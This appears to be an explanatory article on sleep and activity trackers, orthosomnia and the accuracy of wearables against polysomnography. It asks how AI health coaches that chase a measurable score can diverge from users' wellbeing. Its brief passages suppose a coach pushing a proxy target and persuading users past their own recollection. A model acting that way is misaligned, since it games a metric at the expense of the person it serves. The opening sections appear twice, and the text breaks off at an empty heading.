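# Orthosomnia and metric anxiety: what health trackers show about AI coaches that pursue measurable targets

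## What trackers measure and what a health assistant adds

A health tracker is a consumer device, usually a watch, ring or band, that records signals from the body and turns them into numbers its owner can follow, such as hours slept, steps walked, calories burned, heart rhythm and glucose. Sleep tracking is now common. In a June 2025 survey of 2,007 American adults commissioned by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, a medical association, 48% had used a device or app to monitor their sleep (56% of men and 40% of women), up from 35% in 2023. The 48% includes anyone who has ever tried a tracker, so the share wearing one on a given night is presumably lower. The Academy also reports that 55% change their behaviour because of their tracker data, which must mean 55% of users, since fewer than half of adults have used one.

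Health trackers are meant to change behaviour, and for many people this change may do some good. But some users become anxious about the numbers, and a few become ill pursuing them. Sleep clinicians call one version of this orthosomnia, an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep that tracker data often reinforces.

A health assistant is a newer kind of software, now usually built on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), that reads a person's health data and advises them on what to do. It can talk with someone every day and coach them toward a better number. A better number may not leave the person better off, and judging whether it does requires knowing where the number comes from.

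### One night, from sensor to advice

A watch worn overnight collects most of its data from two sensors. An accelerometer measures wrist movement. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and detects changes in blood volume with each heartbeat, which gives the pulse rate and the small variations in timing between beats. These are measurements, though movement, skin pigmentation and stray light can all disturb the optical signal. The watch sends the data to a phone, which uploads it to the company's server. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (2026) describes how a proprietary algorithm then processes the data there.

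A sleep laboratory identifies sleep mainly from brain activity. Its standard test, polysomnography, also records eye movement and muscle activity, and a technician labels every 30 seconds of the night as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. A wrist device records none of these signals, as the review *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026) points out, so the app has to infer sleep from movement and heartbeat. When people fall asleep, they move less, their heart slows, and the timing between beats varies more. The algorithm uses these changes to label each stretch of the night as awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep.

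Then a formula turns the labels into a score. Each company designs its own formula, so trackers that label a night identically can still score it differently. Apple's published outline gives up to 50 points for how long the wearer slept, 30 for a consistent bedtime and 20 for few interruptions. The bedtime points depend on when the wearer fell asleep over the last 13 nights, so someone who goes to bed late one night can lose points even after eight unbroken hours of sleep. Withings' *What is the Sleep score* lists a different formula, which counts the share of the night spent in deep sleep. Google's formula scores restlessness and the time taken to reach "sound sleep" separately, and compares them with targets that depend on age and gender.

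Companies also choose the words attached to the score. MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025) reported that Apple changed its bands in November 2025, so that a 75 went from "High" to "OK". Apple had a decent reason, since five or six hours of restless sleep could earn a "High" under the old bands, but the sleeper hadn't changed. Google likewise warns users that its new algorithm may lower their score by several points, and adds, "Your sleep hasn't suddenly gotten worse."

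Finally, the app shows the score beside a goal or a grade, perhaps with advice. Google says most users average between 72 and 83, and "Good" starts at 80, so a typical sleeper will often see "Fair" in the morning. Google tells users who feel rested despite a low score, "Always trust your body first", which seems right to me given the evidence below. Users cannot turn the score off, according to the same help page.

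## What trackers measure and what a health assistant adds

A health tracker is a consumer device, usually a watch, ring or band, that turns signals from the body into measurements its owner can follow, such as hours slept, steps walked, calories burned, heart rhythm and glucose. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine, a medical association, commissioned a survey of 2,007 American adults in June 2025, which found that 48% had used a device or app to monitor their sleep, up from 35% in 2023. Men (56%) were more likely to have done so than women (40%). These figures include anyone who has ever tried a tracker, so the share wearing one on a given night is presumably lower. The Academy also reports that 55% change their behaviour because of what a tracker shows them. This must mean 55% of users, since fewer than half of adults have used one.

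Trackers are meant to change behaviour, and this may do many people some good. But some users become anxious about the numbers, and a few become ill pursuing them. One form of this is orthosomnia, an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep that tracker data often reinforces.

Health assistants are a newer development. They are software that reads a person's health data and advises them on what to do, now usually built on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). An assistant can coach someone toward a better number every day, in conversation. A better number doesn't necessarily mean the person is better off, and judging whether it does requires knowing where the number comes from.

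### One night, from sensor to advice

A watch worn overnight relies mainly on two sensors. An accelerometer measures wrist movement. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and detects the changes in blood volume with each heartbeat, which give the pulse rate and the small variations in timing between beats. Movement, skin pigmentation and stray light can all disturb the optical signal. The watch sends these measurements to a phone, which uploads them to a server, where, as *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (2026) describes, a proprietary algorithm processes them.

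The app infers sleep stages from indirect signals. A sleep laboratory identifies sleep mainly from brain activity. Its standard test, polysomnography, also records eye movement and muscle activity, and a technician labels every 30 seconds of the night as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. The review *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026) points out that a wrist device has no access to brain signals. But when people fall asleep, they move less, their heart slows, and the time between beats varies more. The device's algorithm uses this pattern to label each stretch of the night as awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep.

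Then a formula turns the labels into a score. Each company chooses its own formula, so three watches could label every minute of a night identically and still give different scores. Apple gives up to 50 points for how long the wearer slept, 30 for a consistent bedtime and 20 for few interruptions. The bedtime points depend on when the wearer fell asleep over the last 13 nights, so someone who goes to bed unusually late and sleeps eight unbroken hours can still lose points. Withings' *What is the Sleep score* lists a different formula, which includes the share of the night spent in deep sleep. Google scores restlessness and the time taken to reach "sound sleep" separately, and compares the results with targets that depend on age and gender.

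Companies also choose the words attached to a score. MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025) reported that Apple was changing its bands in November 2025, so that a 75 went from "High" to "OK". Apple had a decent reason, since five or six hours of restless sleep could earn a "High" under the old bands, but nothing about the sleeper had changed. Google likewise warns users that its new algorithm may lower their score by several points, and tells them their "sleep hasn't suddenly gotten worse."

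Finally, the app shows the score beside a goal or a grade, perhaps with advice. Google says most users average between 72 and 83, and its "Good" band starts at 80, so a typical sleeper will often be graded "Fair". Google advises users who feel rested despite a low score to "Always trust your body first". That is good advice, but according to the same help page, users cannot turn the score off.

### How well trackers agree with the laboratory

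*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports on 62 adults, 52 of them men, who each spent a night in a sleep laboratory in Antwerp. Some were healthy and others had suspected sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Each underwent polysomnography while wearing two to four trackers, and the researchers compared the trackers' labels with the polysomnography labels for every 30 seconds.

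| Device | Nights | Sleep correctly detected | Wakefulness correctly detected | Minutes awake after first falling asleep: laboratory | The same: device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | 96% | 52% | 58 | 37 |
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | 93% | 49% | 54 | 42 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | 92% | 48% | 64 | 47 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | 94% | 40% | 61 | 42 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | 94% | 31% | 64 | 16 |
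| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | 96% | 29% | 42 | 4 |

Every device detected more than nine-tenths of sleep, and the best of them detected about half of wakefulness. They overestimated total sleep by an average of 6 to 40 minutes, depending on the device. The errors also varied widely between people. Even for the Apple Watch, the most consistent of the six, the expected error for an individual ranged from about 38 minutes too little sleep to 78 minutes too much. The devices were less accurate at measuring sleep stages. The Apple Watch reported 46 minutes of deep sleep where the laboratory found 71, and the Whoop reported 92 where the laboratory found 61. Schyvens and colleagues conclude that the Apple Watch and the two Fitbits are good enough to follow large, lasting changes in a person's sleep, which is a much weaker claim than saying they measure a single night accurately.

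Wakefulness is much harder to detect than sleep, mostly because a person lying awake but still moves about as little as a person asleep. Measuring the pulse as well helps. *Accuracy of Wristband Fitbit Models in Assessing Sleep* (Haghayegh, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found that movement-only Fitbits had detected 10–52% of wakefulness, against 58–69% for models that also used heart signals. But all six of the Antwerp devices had a pulse sensor, and they still missed about half or more of wakefulness.

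Overall accuracy figures tend to hide how much wakefulness trackers miss, because most of a normal night is sleep. *Performance of wearable finger ring trackers for diagnostic sleep measurement* (Herberger, Aurnhammer and colleagues, 2025) found that, in sleep-clinic patients, the Oura ring was right about 85% of the time overall but detected only 46% of wakefulness. If a person sleeps seven hours out of eight in bed, a device that catches 95% of sleep and 50% of wakefulness labels 89% of the night correctly. It reports 7 hours 9 minutes of sleep, only 9 minutes too much. A device that labelled every minute "asleep" would score 87.5%. If the person instead sleeps five hours and lies awake for three, the first device reports 6 hours 15 minutes of sleep, an overestimate of an hour and a quarter.

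*Wearables as Translational Physiomarkers and Clinical Endpoints in Insomnia Research* (Spoormaker and Blaskovich, 2025) reports that people with insomnia lie still in bed while awake "for quite a bit", so motion sensors alone cannot detect that they are awake. Spoormaker and Blaskovich also complain that companies train their algorithms mostly on healthy young sleepers and keep changing them without disclosing how they work. Their criticisms are more persuasive because they want wearables to become the standard measure in insomnia trials.

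Direct tests in patients mostly show the same thing. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on 98 people from a sleep clinic. It labelled 83.0% of the night correctly in patients with insomnia and 89.9% in people without a sleep disorder. It detected 38% of wakefulness in the first group and 46% in the second, but with only 30 insomnia patients, the difference in wakefulness detected could be chance. Errors grew as sleep got shorter and more broken. *Beyond the Hype?* (2026) disrupted, shortened and extended the sleep of 18 people over five nights at home and found the same pattern with newer devices.

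The exception is *Validation of Fitbit Charge 4 for assessing sleep in Chinese patients* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Among 37 people with chronic insomnia, the Fitbit detected 62% of wakefulness, compared with 36% for a research-grade motion tracker, and its average for time awake was only about three minutes off. These are respectable results, but the patients slept about seven hours in the laboratory and were asleep for 91% of their time in bed, so the device wasn't tested on many bad nights. It also reported 73 minutes of deep sleep when there were 114, so someone already worried about their sleep would have seen a shortage that did not exist.

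One of the more favourable results comes from *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins and colleagues, 2024), which found 91–93% agreement on sleep versus wakefulness for an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch. The participants were healthy and no older than 50, so a buyer with insomnia who reads that figure on a product page can't assume it applies to them.

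Tracker errors carry over to advice. Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I), the standard psychological treatment, relies on figures such as time awake during the night and sleep efficiency, the share of the night spent asleep (*The untapped potential of ballistographic technology in behavioural sleep medicine*, 2026). In Antwerp, the Garmin's average sleep efficiency was 99%, against 91% in the laboratory, so a health assistant using the Garmin's figure would find almost nothing to treat.

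### Proxy, wellbeing outcome and divergence

A sleep score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, such as being well rested. The proxy is meant to serve the wellbeing outcome, which is how a person feels and functions, and their long-term health. Divergence means that the proxy improves while the wellbeing outcome gets worse.

In an invented but ordinary example, someone who is tired at work starts following a sleep score. The score rises with longer sleep and a regular bedtime, so they go to bed at half past nine, turn down evening invitations, and lie quietly in the dark until they fall asleep. The watch counts some of this waiting as sleep. After two months their average score has risen from 72 to 84, but they are more tired than before, have begun to dread bedtime, and hardly see their friends.

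A sleep score can diverge from how a person feels even if the tracker is accurate, though inaccuracy makes this easier. If every extra minute had been real sleep, the person could still be lonelier and more anxious than when they started. And a tracker that is wrong by the same 20 minutes every night can still show a trend. Divergence means that the score and the feeling move in opposite directions over time, so detecting it requires measuring both. A score that just doesn't match how the person feels on particular mornings is a noisy proxy. For example, one reader commenting under the MacRumors report described waking up feeling "crappy" with an 89 and good with a 73.

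Researchers can easily measure only a proxy, or assume that improving it will improve the outcome it stands for. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* (2026), the protocol for a pilot randomised trial in Mexico City, makes the average Samsung sleep score its primary outcome, partly because users see that number and try to improve it. The protocol states that the composite score has not been validated against polysomnography. The trial also includes a questionnaire on how well participants think they sleep, which could reveal a divergence from the score. But the protocol describes the questionnaire as confirming that better scores go with better perceived sleep, which the trial would need to test.

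### Display, target and plan

Some products only display the number. The owner decides whether to look, what counts as good, and what to do about it. They can follow the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice to check the data only in the morning and not obsess over it.

Other products set a target. If the app has a goal of seven and a half hours, sleeping six hours and fifty minutes becomes a shortfall. In practice, the line between displaying data and setting a target is blurry. Google's sleep score looks like a display, but a grade of "Poor" and a comparison with targets for the user's age function much like a goal, even if the user never chose one.

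The most active health assistants make plans and persuade the user to follow them toward the target. They pick tonight's bedtime, suggest skipping the run, give reasons, and follow up the next day. Google's paid coach, for instance, "proactively advises adjustments" to training based on a readiness score, a daily estimate of how recovered the body is. A measurement error can then affect both the plan and the advice. A person who remembers lying awake for an hour can dismiss a display showing four minutes. If an assistant has already built the week's schedule on that figure, the person has to notice the mistake and successfully argue against a fluent, reasonable-sounding explanation.

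Unlike a bare display, an assistant can also ask people how they feel. It could record the answer alongside the score and drop a target when the two don't match. Whether it does so depends on what its makers built it to improve.

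## Recognising insomnia driven by a sleep tracker

The word orthosomnia comes from a clinical report on three patients. *Orthosomnia* (Baron, Abbott and colleagues, 2017) describes a growing number of people who sought treatment after diagnosing themselves with a sleep disorder because a tracker showed light or restless periods. The neurologist Sabra Abbott explains on the website of the hospital group Northwestern Medicine that the name echoes orthorexia, an unhealthy fixation with healthy eating. Kelly Baron, the psychologist who led the work, told the medical magazine The Hospitalist that patients had begun "shoving their data in front of us" and fixating on one number, such as seven hours of sleep.

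### Three patients

*Sleep trackers can prompt sleep problems*, a news release from Rush University, where Baron then worked, describes Mr. R, a 40-year-old man who wanted his tracker to show at least eight hours of sleep every night. He put pressure on himself at bedtime to reach that number, which made every night something he could fail at. Sleep doctors generally recommend at least seven hours for adults, so a night of seven and a half hours fell short only of his own goal. Trackers at the time relied mainly on movement and could easily be wrong by that half hour.

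Ms. B's tracker indicated that she was sleeping poorly, but polysomnography during a night in the laboratory showed that she had slept deeply. According to Rush University, when the clinicians told her this, she asked why her Fitbit showed the opposite. She treated the wristband as the standard, even though polysomnography was the most thorough test available.

The third patient got his tracker from a family member. He took the data to his doctor, who ordered a sleep study that found sleep apnoea. He then told people that the tracker had diagnosed him. Baron disagreed in an interview with MDedge, a medical news site, saying that the data had only started the conversation with his doctor and that the diagnosis came from the sleep study. That's correct, but he might not have had the conversation without the tracker. He arguably benefited overall, although people often cite this three-patient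 paper as evidence of harm.

The clinicians did not change any of the three patients' views of their tracker data, according to WINK Sleep's *What is Orthosomnia?*, and one patient trusted the data despite not remembering the awakenings it showed. Baron and colleagues suggest that this was because the tracker often matched how patients felt about their sleep better than the laboratory results did. A bad score gives someone who wakes up tired an explanation, which a normal sleep study takes away without relieving the tiredness. CBT-I relies partly on getting people to question their beliefs about sleep, which is harder when a tracker can reinforce those beliefs every morning. The index terms for Baron and colleagues' paper also include "Lost to Follow-Up", so at least one patient presumably left before anyone could record an outcome.

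Three patients show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether the tracker started it. Ms. B may have felt unrested long before she owned a Fitbit, in which case the device put numbers on a complaint she already had.

### Attention, intention and effort

The usual explanation of how a tracker could keep someone awake is based on an older theory of insomnia, which Colin Espie and colleagues set out in 2006. Good sleepers fall asleep without trying to or paying attention to it. According to the theory, insomnia persists when a person starts to monitor themselves for signs of sleep or wakefulness (attention), then makes falling asleep a deliberate aim (intention), and then works at it (effort). All three make the person more alert, which keeps them awake and gives them more to monitor.

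Pham (2026), a psychiatrist and sleep physician, applies this to trackers in an editorial also titled *Orthosomnia*. Every score, awakening or missed target can become another thing to interpret and correct. Pham suggests that the measurement itself may cause less stress than feeling obliged to act on it.

Suppose someone who normally sleeps from eleven to six sees a score of 68 on Tuesday morning. They put that afternoon's tiredness down to it and go to bed at half past nine to make up the loss. They aren't sleepy yet, so they lie still, check whether they are drifting off, and work out how many hours are left. They fall asleep at eleven as usual, or later, because the checking has woken them up. If the watch notices the wakeful hour and a half, Wednesday's score is low too and the person tries harder. If the watch mistakes much of it for sleep, as trackers often do, the score goes up and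 the early bedtime looks like a success. Either way they are likely to go to bed early again, and over weeks the bed becomes a place where they lie awake. (Sleep restriction therapy, a part of CBT-I, does the reverse and shortens the time in bed.)

Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence that the whole cycle occurs in tracker users. In a qualitative study of 75 users, Aupetit and colleagues (2019) described people who stayed in bed longer to raise their scores and gave up anything they did in bed that might lower them, which supports the middle of the cycle. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a questionnaire called the Bergen Orthosomnia Scale, supports the role of effort. Among 473 British adults, those who tried harder to sleep were more likely to have a preoccupation with sleep that interfered with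 their lives (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match).

But when Guldbrandsen and colleagues accounted for other traits, such as obsessive-compulsive symptoms and mistaken beliefs about sleep, effort no longer predicted anything. The correlation is therefore weak support for the theory, though this result doesn't refute it, because those traits overlap with effort and adjusting for them may remove part of effort itself. Pham, too, calls the cycle only a plausible mechanism. Researchers can't learn what sets the cycle off from a survey taken at one moment, but they can from experiments with sham feedback, which change the number people see without changing their sleep.

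### Orthosomnia and its neighbours

Orthosomnia is not a recognised diagnosis, so no test separates it cleanly from other problems. One person can also have several of these problems at once. A clinician, or anyone assessing a health assistant, can try to find out what keeps the trouble going.

Insomnia means difficulty falling asleep, difficulty staying asleep or waking too early, along with trouble during the day. Insomnia and preoccupation with a sleep score can each occur without the other. When they occur together, the tracker is more likely to be a cause if sleep got worse after the person began following the score and improves when they stop looking at it. This pattern is not conclusive, because people often buy a tracker when their sleep is already getting worse, and periods of bad sleep often end without any intervention.

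Someone with general health anxiety may worry about their sleep this month and a mole or a headache the next, while someone with orthosomnia keeps worrying about sleep. The two conditions overlap, but Guldbrandsen and colleagues found that interference from sleep preoccupation correlated more strongly with obsessive-compulsive symptoms (0.51) than with health anxiety (0.32). Only the link with obsessive-compulsive symptoms remained when they adjusted for the other variables. On this evidence, rules, checking and an inability to let one bad night go are better signs of orthosomnia than fear of illness.

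People with sleep-state misperception, also called paradoxical insomnia, underestimate how long they sleep. They may sleep for six or seven hours by polysomnography and be sure that they slept for two or three. This is an easy mistake because people remember lying awake but not falling asleep. Both the misperception and the dread that can accompany it can occur without a tracker. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that bedtime can become "a living hell" for someone whose sleep is barely different from that of a poor sleeper who pays it no attention.

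In misperception, the person forms the false belief without a device, while in orthosomnia a device supplies the belief or makes it more convincing. Ms. B could be an example of either. One way to tell is to have the person write down how they slept before they see the score. If they write "terrible", the score did not cause that morning's judgement. If they write "fine" but feel exhausted after seeing a 61, it probably did. The check works best when someone has just started using the tracker or has taken a break from it, because after months of low scores they may assume they slept badly before they look.

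Sleep apnoea is the most important condition to rule out. It breaks up sleep in ways the sleeper may not remember, so a worried tracker user with a run of bad scores may be right that something is wrong. In the MDedge interview, Baron advises asking the usual clinical questions, such as whether the person snores and whether sleep refreshes them, and giving the tracker data little weight.

To recognise the preoccupation itself, Pham proposes asking whether the data "remain informative or have begun to govern behavior". The signs are repeated checking, increasingly rigid routines, more time in bed, and changing plans in response to small fluctuations. The most telling sign is that the person judges the night more by the score than by how they get through the day. Any of these can look sensible by itself, and a health assistant may even record some of them, such as an earlier and more regular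 bedtime, as progress.

### How many tracker users have it

Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, made the first attempt to count cases. They reanalysed a survey of 523 adults and counted someone as a case if the person met four conditions:

- They regularly used a wearable device to track their sleep.
- They had insomnia symptoms, meaning at least 6 points out of 24 on the Athens Insomnia Scale.
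- They did not have severe general anxiety, meaning no more than 14 points out of 21 on the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire.
- They scored high on the Anxiety and Preoccupation about Sleep Questionnaire (APSQ), which has ten items and runs from 10 to 50 points.

The APSQ has no established cut-off, so Jahrami and colleagues tried several and reported three main estimates. The last column below gives the rates recalculated for tracker users alone. These better estimate how common the condition is among them, because only users could qualify as cases.

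| APSQ score needed | Cases | Share of all 523 adults | Share of the 187 tracker users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 16 | 3.0% | 9% |
| 35 or more | 45 | 8.6% | 24% |
| 30 or more | 73 | 14.0% | 39% |

(The paper's abstract gives 176 users, but 187 matches both the results and the stated 35.8%.)

A range of 9% to 39% is too wide to be a useful estimate, and the two lower cut-offs are low for this group. The median tracker user scored 35, so at least half of all users reached the middle cut-off. The median non-user scored 30, which meets the lenient cut-off. Before applying the APSQ, Jahrami and colleagues had narrowed the sample to 83 tracker users with insomnia symptoms and without severe anxiety, and 73 of those 83 scored 30 or more. The 14% figure is therefore close to the share of participants who have insomnia symptoms and use a tracker.

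The bigger problem is that the definition doesn't require any link between the worry and the device. A person who has slept badly for twenty years, worries about it, and wears a watch that records sleep would meet all four conditions. Guldbrandsen and colleagues similarly object that the APSQ was based on statements by insomnia patients and was never meant to measure orthosomnia. Tracker users scored higher on it than non-users, but people who worry about their sleep may be more likely to buy trackers.

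The definition would also miss anyone who became severely anxious in general from following a sleep score, because the anxiety condition excludes them. That condition removed 50 of the 187 tracker users (27%), compared with 56 of the 336 non-users (17%).

Despite the paper's title, none of its percentages should be used as an estimate for the general population. The participants' median age was 21, and 81% were women. Jahrami and colleagues had excluded anyone with a chronic medical or psychiatric condition, yet a fifth of the participants scored in the severe range for anxiety, which is strange for a supposedly healthy sample.

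### Preoccupation without a tracker

Guldbrandsen and colleagues left tracker ownership out of their definition of orthosomnia. They reworded items from orthorexia questionnaires to refer to sleep, then asked 493 sleep researchers which ones to keep, and 34 replied. They gave the 28 remaining statements to 994 British adults and looked for sets of statements that people tended to answer alike.

The final scale has two sets of six statements. One measures interference, for example whether the person talks about sleep so much that it annoys friends and family. The other measures rigidity, such as never allowing oneself to depart from a sleep routine. Guldbrandsen and colleagues dropped a separate set of two statements about sleep apps.

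Guldbrandsen and colleagues dropped the set for a mostly technical reason, so its removal is weak evidence that devices hardly matter. They required at least five strongly related statements, and this set had only two, although those two belonged together very clearly. Answers to them correlated only modestly with interference (0.33) and rigidity (0.36), which correlated at 0.60 with each other. More importantly, the two statements measured optimism about apps, since both were claims that tracking with an app would help the person sleep. None of the 28 statements covered whether a bad score upsets the person or changes their plans. Guldbrandsen and colleagues say that tracking may still belong in the definition.

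The scale does support the more modest claim that people can be rigid and preoccupied about sleep without a device. So an assistant's developer can't assume that the product caused every user's preoccupation, or that removing the score will cure it. The scale can't measure how much a device adds.

The scale has two halves, rigidity and interference, and a high interference score is more concerning. People with more insomnia symptoms reported more interference (a correlation of 0.28) but were no more rigid than other people, and were less rigid after adjustment for other traits. Conscientious people scored higher on rigidity and lower on interference. Someone who keeps a strict bedtime, sleeps well and still sees their friends may just like routine. There is more reason to worry if they are losing friends because of the bedtime. The scale has no clinical cut-off yet, so a score can show that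 one person is more preoccupied than another, but not that either is ill.

### What users report

Two national surveys asked people who use trackers whether the trackers upset them, and got very different answers. *Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults in Norway, and *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (Dion, Porteous and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Canadians aged 16 and over. The percentages given below for the trackers' effects are shares of users, not of everyone who answered.

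| | Norway (Berge and colleagues) | Canada (Dion and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | September 2024 | September 2021 |
| Respondents | 1,002 | 1,200 |
| Had ever tracked their sleep | 461 (46%), with any sleep app | 231 (19%), with a wearable |
| Reported better sleep | 13% | about 45% |
| Reported worse sleep | 2.6% | about 4.5% |
| Worry or stress | 16.5% more worried | about 45% reported a positive effect on stress |

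The Norwegian percentages in the table differ slightly from those in the paper's text, which are 15.4% for better sleep, 2.3% for worse sleep and 17.8% for more worry. Berge and colleagues present those as results for all 461 users, but they are identical to the results for the 214 men. For example, 33 of the men, or 15.4%, reported better sleep. The table's figures include the women's answers too. The correction is small and changes no conclusion. As shares of all 1,002 respondents, the table's figures would be about 6% for better sleep, 1% for worse sleep and 8% for more worry.

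Most of the gap between 13% and 45% probably comes from differences in the questions. Berge and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the app had helped improve their sleep, with equal numbers of options for agreeing and disagreeing. Dion and colleagues offered "somewhat positive", "positive" and "very positive" but only one "negative", along with "no impact" and "varied across time", so people with even a vaguely good impression of their Fitbit had a positive option to choose. The Norwegian questions about worry and stress had the opposite bias. They asked only whether the app had made things worse, so people whose tracker had reassured them could only disagree.

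The Norwegian results are more useful for recognising harm because they separate worry from sleep. About six times as many users reported more worry as reported worse sleep, so most of the people whose app worried them evidently didn't think it had damaged their sleep. A product team that asks only about sleep will miss most of the complaints. Nearly a quarter of users aged 18 to 35 reported more worry, compared with 5% of those over 65, which is another reason not to apply rates from Jahrami's young sample to everyone.

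The evidence that people with insomnia are a susceptible subgroup is less clear than the Norwegian paper's abstract suggests. On a combined scale of negative effects from 5 to 25, users with insomnia averaged 11.6 and users without it 10.2. But when Berge and colleagues analysed each complaint separately and adjusted for age, sex and education, insomnia no longer predicted any of them. This may be partly because of how they grouped the answers. Among users without insomnia, 63% disagreed that the app had made them more worried, compared with 41% of those with insomnia. Most of that difference came from users with insomnia choosing "neither agree nor disagree" more often, which the adjusted analysis counted as disagreement. People with insomnia were less likely to say that the app hadn't made them more worried, which is weaker evidence of harm than if they had been more likely to say that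 it had.

Both surveys relied on people's judgement of how a tracker had affected them, often from memory. In the Norwegian survey, only a fifth of those invited took part, and the invitation mentioned sleep and mental health, which may have attracted people with something to report.

Comparing users with non-users avoids the problem of memory but introduces another, because people choose whether to track. Canadian users slept about an hour less than non-users and took 13 minutes longer to fall asleep. After Dion and colleagues accounted for diagnosed sleep disorders, only the difference in sleep duration remained. Anxiety was also associated with a steeper loss of sleep among users than among non-users. This could be because trackers make anxious people sleep worse, or equally because anxious people who sleep badly tend to buy trackers.

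Other comparisons are also hard to interpret. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, a study of people who ran in London in 2016, found that runners who used trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. The paper suggests that they were trying too hard to sleep well, that the crude devices of the time gave them discouraging data, or both. Patient Care Online's *Understanding Wearables and Sleep Quality in Chronic Sleep Disorders* (2026) reports the opposite association. In a survey of 5,000 American adults, people with insomnia who tracked their sleep with a wearable slept better than those who didn't. This is a reason not to assume that trackers generally harm people with insomnia, but, as with the Canadian result, people whose tracker upset them may have already stopped wearing it.

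The American Academy of Sleep Medicine has reported that 76% of American adults lose sleep because they worry about sleep. This figure is not a measure of orthosomnia, because it covers adults in general, whether or not they own a tracker, and worrying about sleep is an ordinary part of insomnia. Even if all of the 48% who had ever tracked their sleep had lost sleep to worry, the total could reach 76% only if more than half of the 52% who had never used a tracker had too. Sleep Clinics' *Orthosomnia Anxiety Crisis* (2026), a marketing article, nonetheless treats a similar figure of 81% as a measure of orthosomnia.

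## Recognising harm from activity, calorie and heart trackers

Harm from activity, calorie and heart trackers looks different from orthosomnia. Unlike sleep, steps and calories respond to effort. A person can walk another mile, skip dinner or take another heart reading, and the harm starts when they do more of this than is good for them. These trackers also have better evidence of benefit than sleep trackers do, so anyone judging the harm has to weigh it against those benefits.

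### What activity trackers achieve

Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*, combined 39 reviews of studies that gave people a pedometer or another activity tracker. The reviews covered about 164,000 people of all ages, healthy and ill. On average, trackers added about 1,800 steps a day and reduced body weight by about 1 kg. The paper also reports 40 more minutes of walking a day, but 1,800 steps take less than 20 minutes at an ordinary pace, so the two averages presumably come from different sets of studies.

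Even 1,800 extra steps a day may be too high an estimate for a modern device. Two analyses of pedometers alone found gains of 1,822 and 2,491 steps, while one of consumer activity trackers found 951. Newer reviews are closer to the lower figure. *Benefits of wearable-based cardiac rehabilitation interventions in secondary prevention* (2025) found 1,060 extra steps a day in people with coronary artery disease, and *Physical activity interventions for older adults* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,297. A thousand steps is about ten minutes of walking. The gain also shrinks with time, from 1,127 steps after four to six months to 494 in studies that ran for up to four years, according to one review that Ferguson and colleagues included.

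Ferguson and colleagues had critically low confidence in 34 of the 39 reviews. But some of the most common faults were in reporting, such as not listing the search terms for every database, and the three most reliable reviews gave similar results.

However, Ferguson and colleagues found little evidence that trackers affect quality of life. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (2026) pooled trials in older adults with health conditions and found that they became more active, but with no benefit for quality of life or mental health. So on average the proxy improves while how people feel stays about the same. People don't feel worse, so this falls short of divergence, and the extra walking may protect health over decades in ways that a short trial can't measure.

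An average can also hide harm to a few people. Most people would notice losing half a standard deviation of quality of life. But if one wearer in twenty lost that much and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, far too little for these trials to detect.

The best-known result against trackers comes from the IDEA trial at the University of Pittsburgh, which Jakicic, Davis and colleagues (2016) reported in *Effect of wearable technology combined with a lifestyle intervention*. The trial enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35, who began with a low-calorie diet, more exercise and group counselling (American College of Cardiology, *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss*, 2016). After six months, about half received an armband that tracked their activity, with a web page for logging food. The others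 recorded both food and exercise on a website. After two years, the armband group had lost 3.5 kg and the other group 5.9 kg.

Both groups lost weight, so the trial doesn't prove that trackers make people fatter, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Both groups also kept records, so it compared two ways of tracking and can't show the effect of tracking itself. There is no good explanation for the difference of 2.4 kg. Fisher and Milligan (2016), in *Wearable technology does not improve weight loss when added to behavioral intervention*, note that the groups did not differ significantly in diet, physical activity or fitness. Perhaps people relied on the armband instead of their own judgement, or ate more because it had recorded a workout, but these are guesses. PEDro, a database that rates trials of physiotherapy, gives the trial 5 out of 10, partly because too many participants dropped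 out.

Some earlier trials found the opposite. *Exercise in Obesity* describes a 51-person trial in which those given both counselling and digital tracking lost 8.8 kg in six months, compared with 3.7 kg for those given counselling alone. The tracking group had the technology from the start, whereas the IDEA participants got theirs after six months and used it for much longer. Trackers may help most while they are new. The best overall estimate is still that they cause a small weight loss, but the IDEA result is a good reason not to assume that adding a device to a working programme will improve it.

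### Guilt and compulsive exercise

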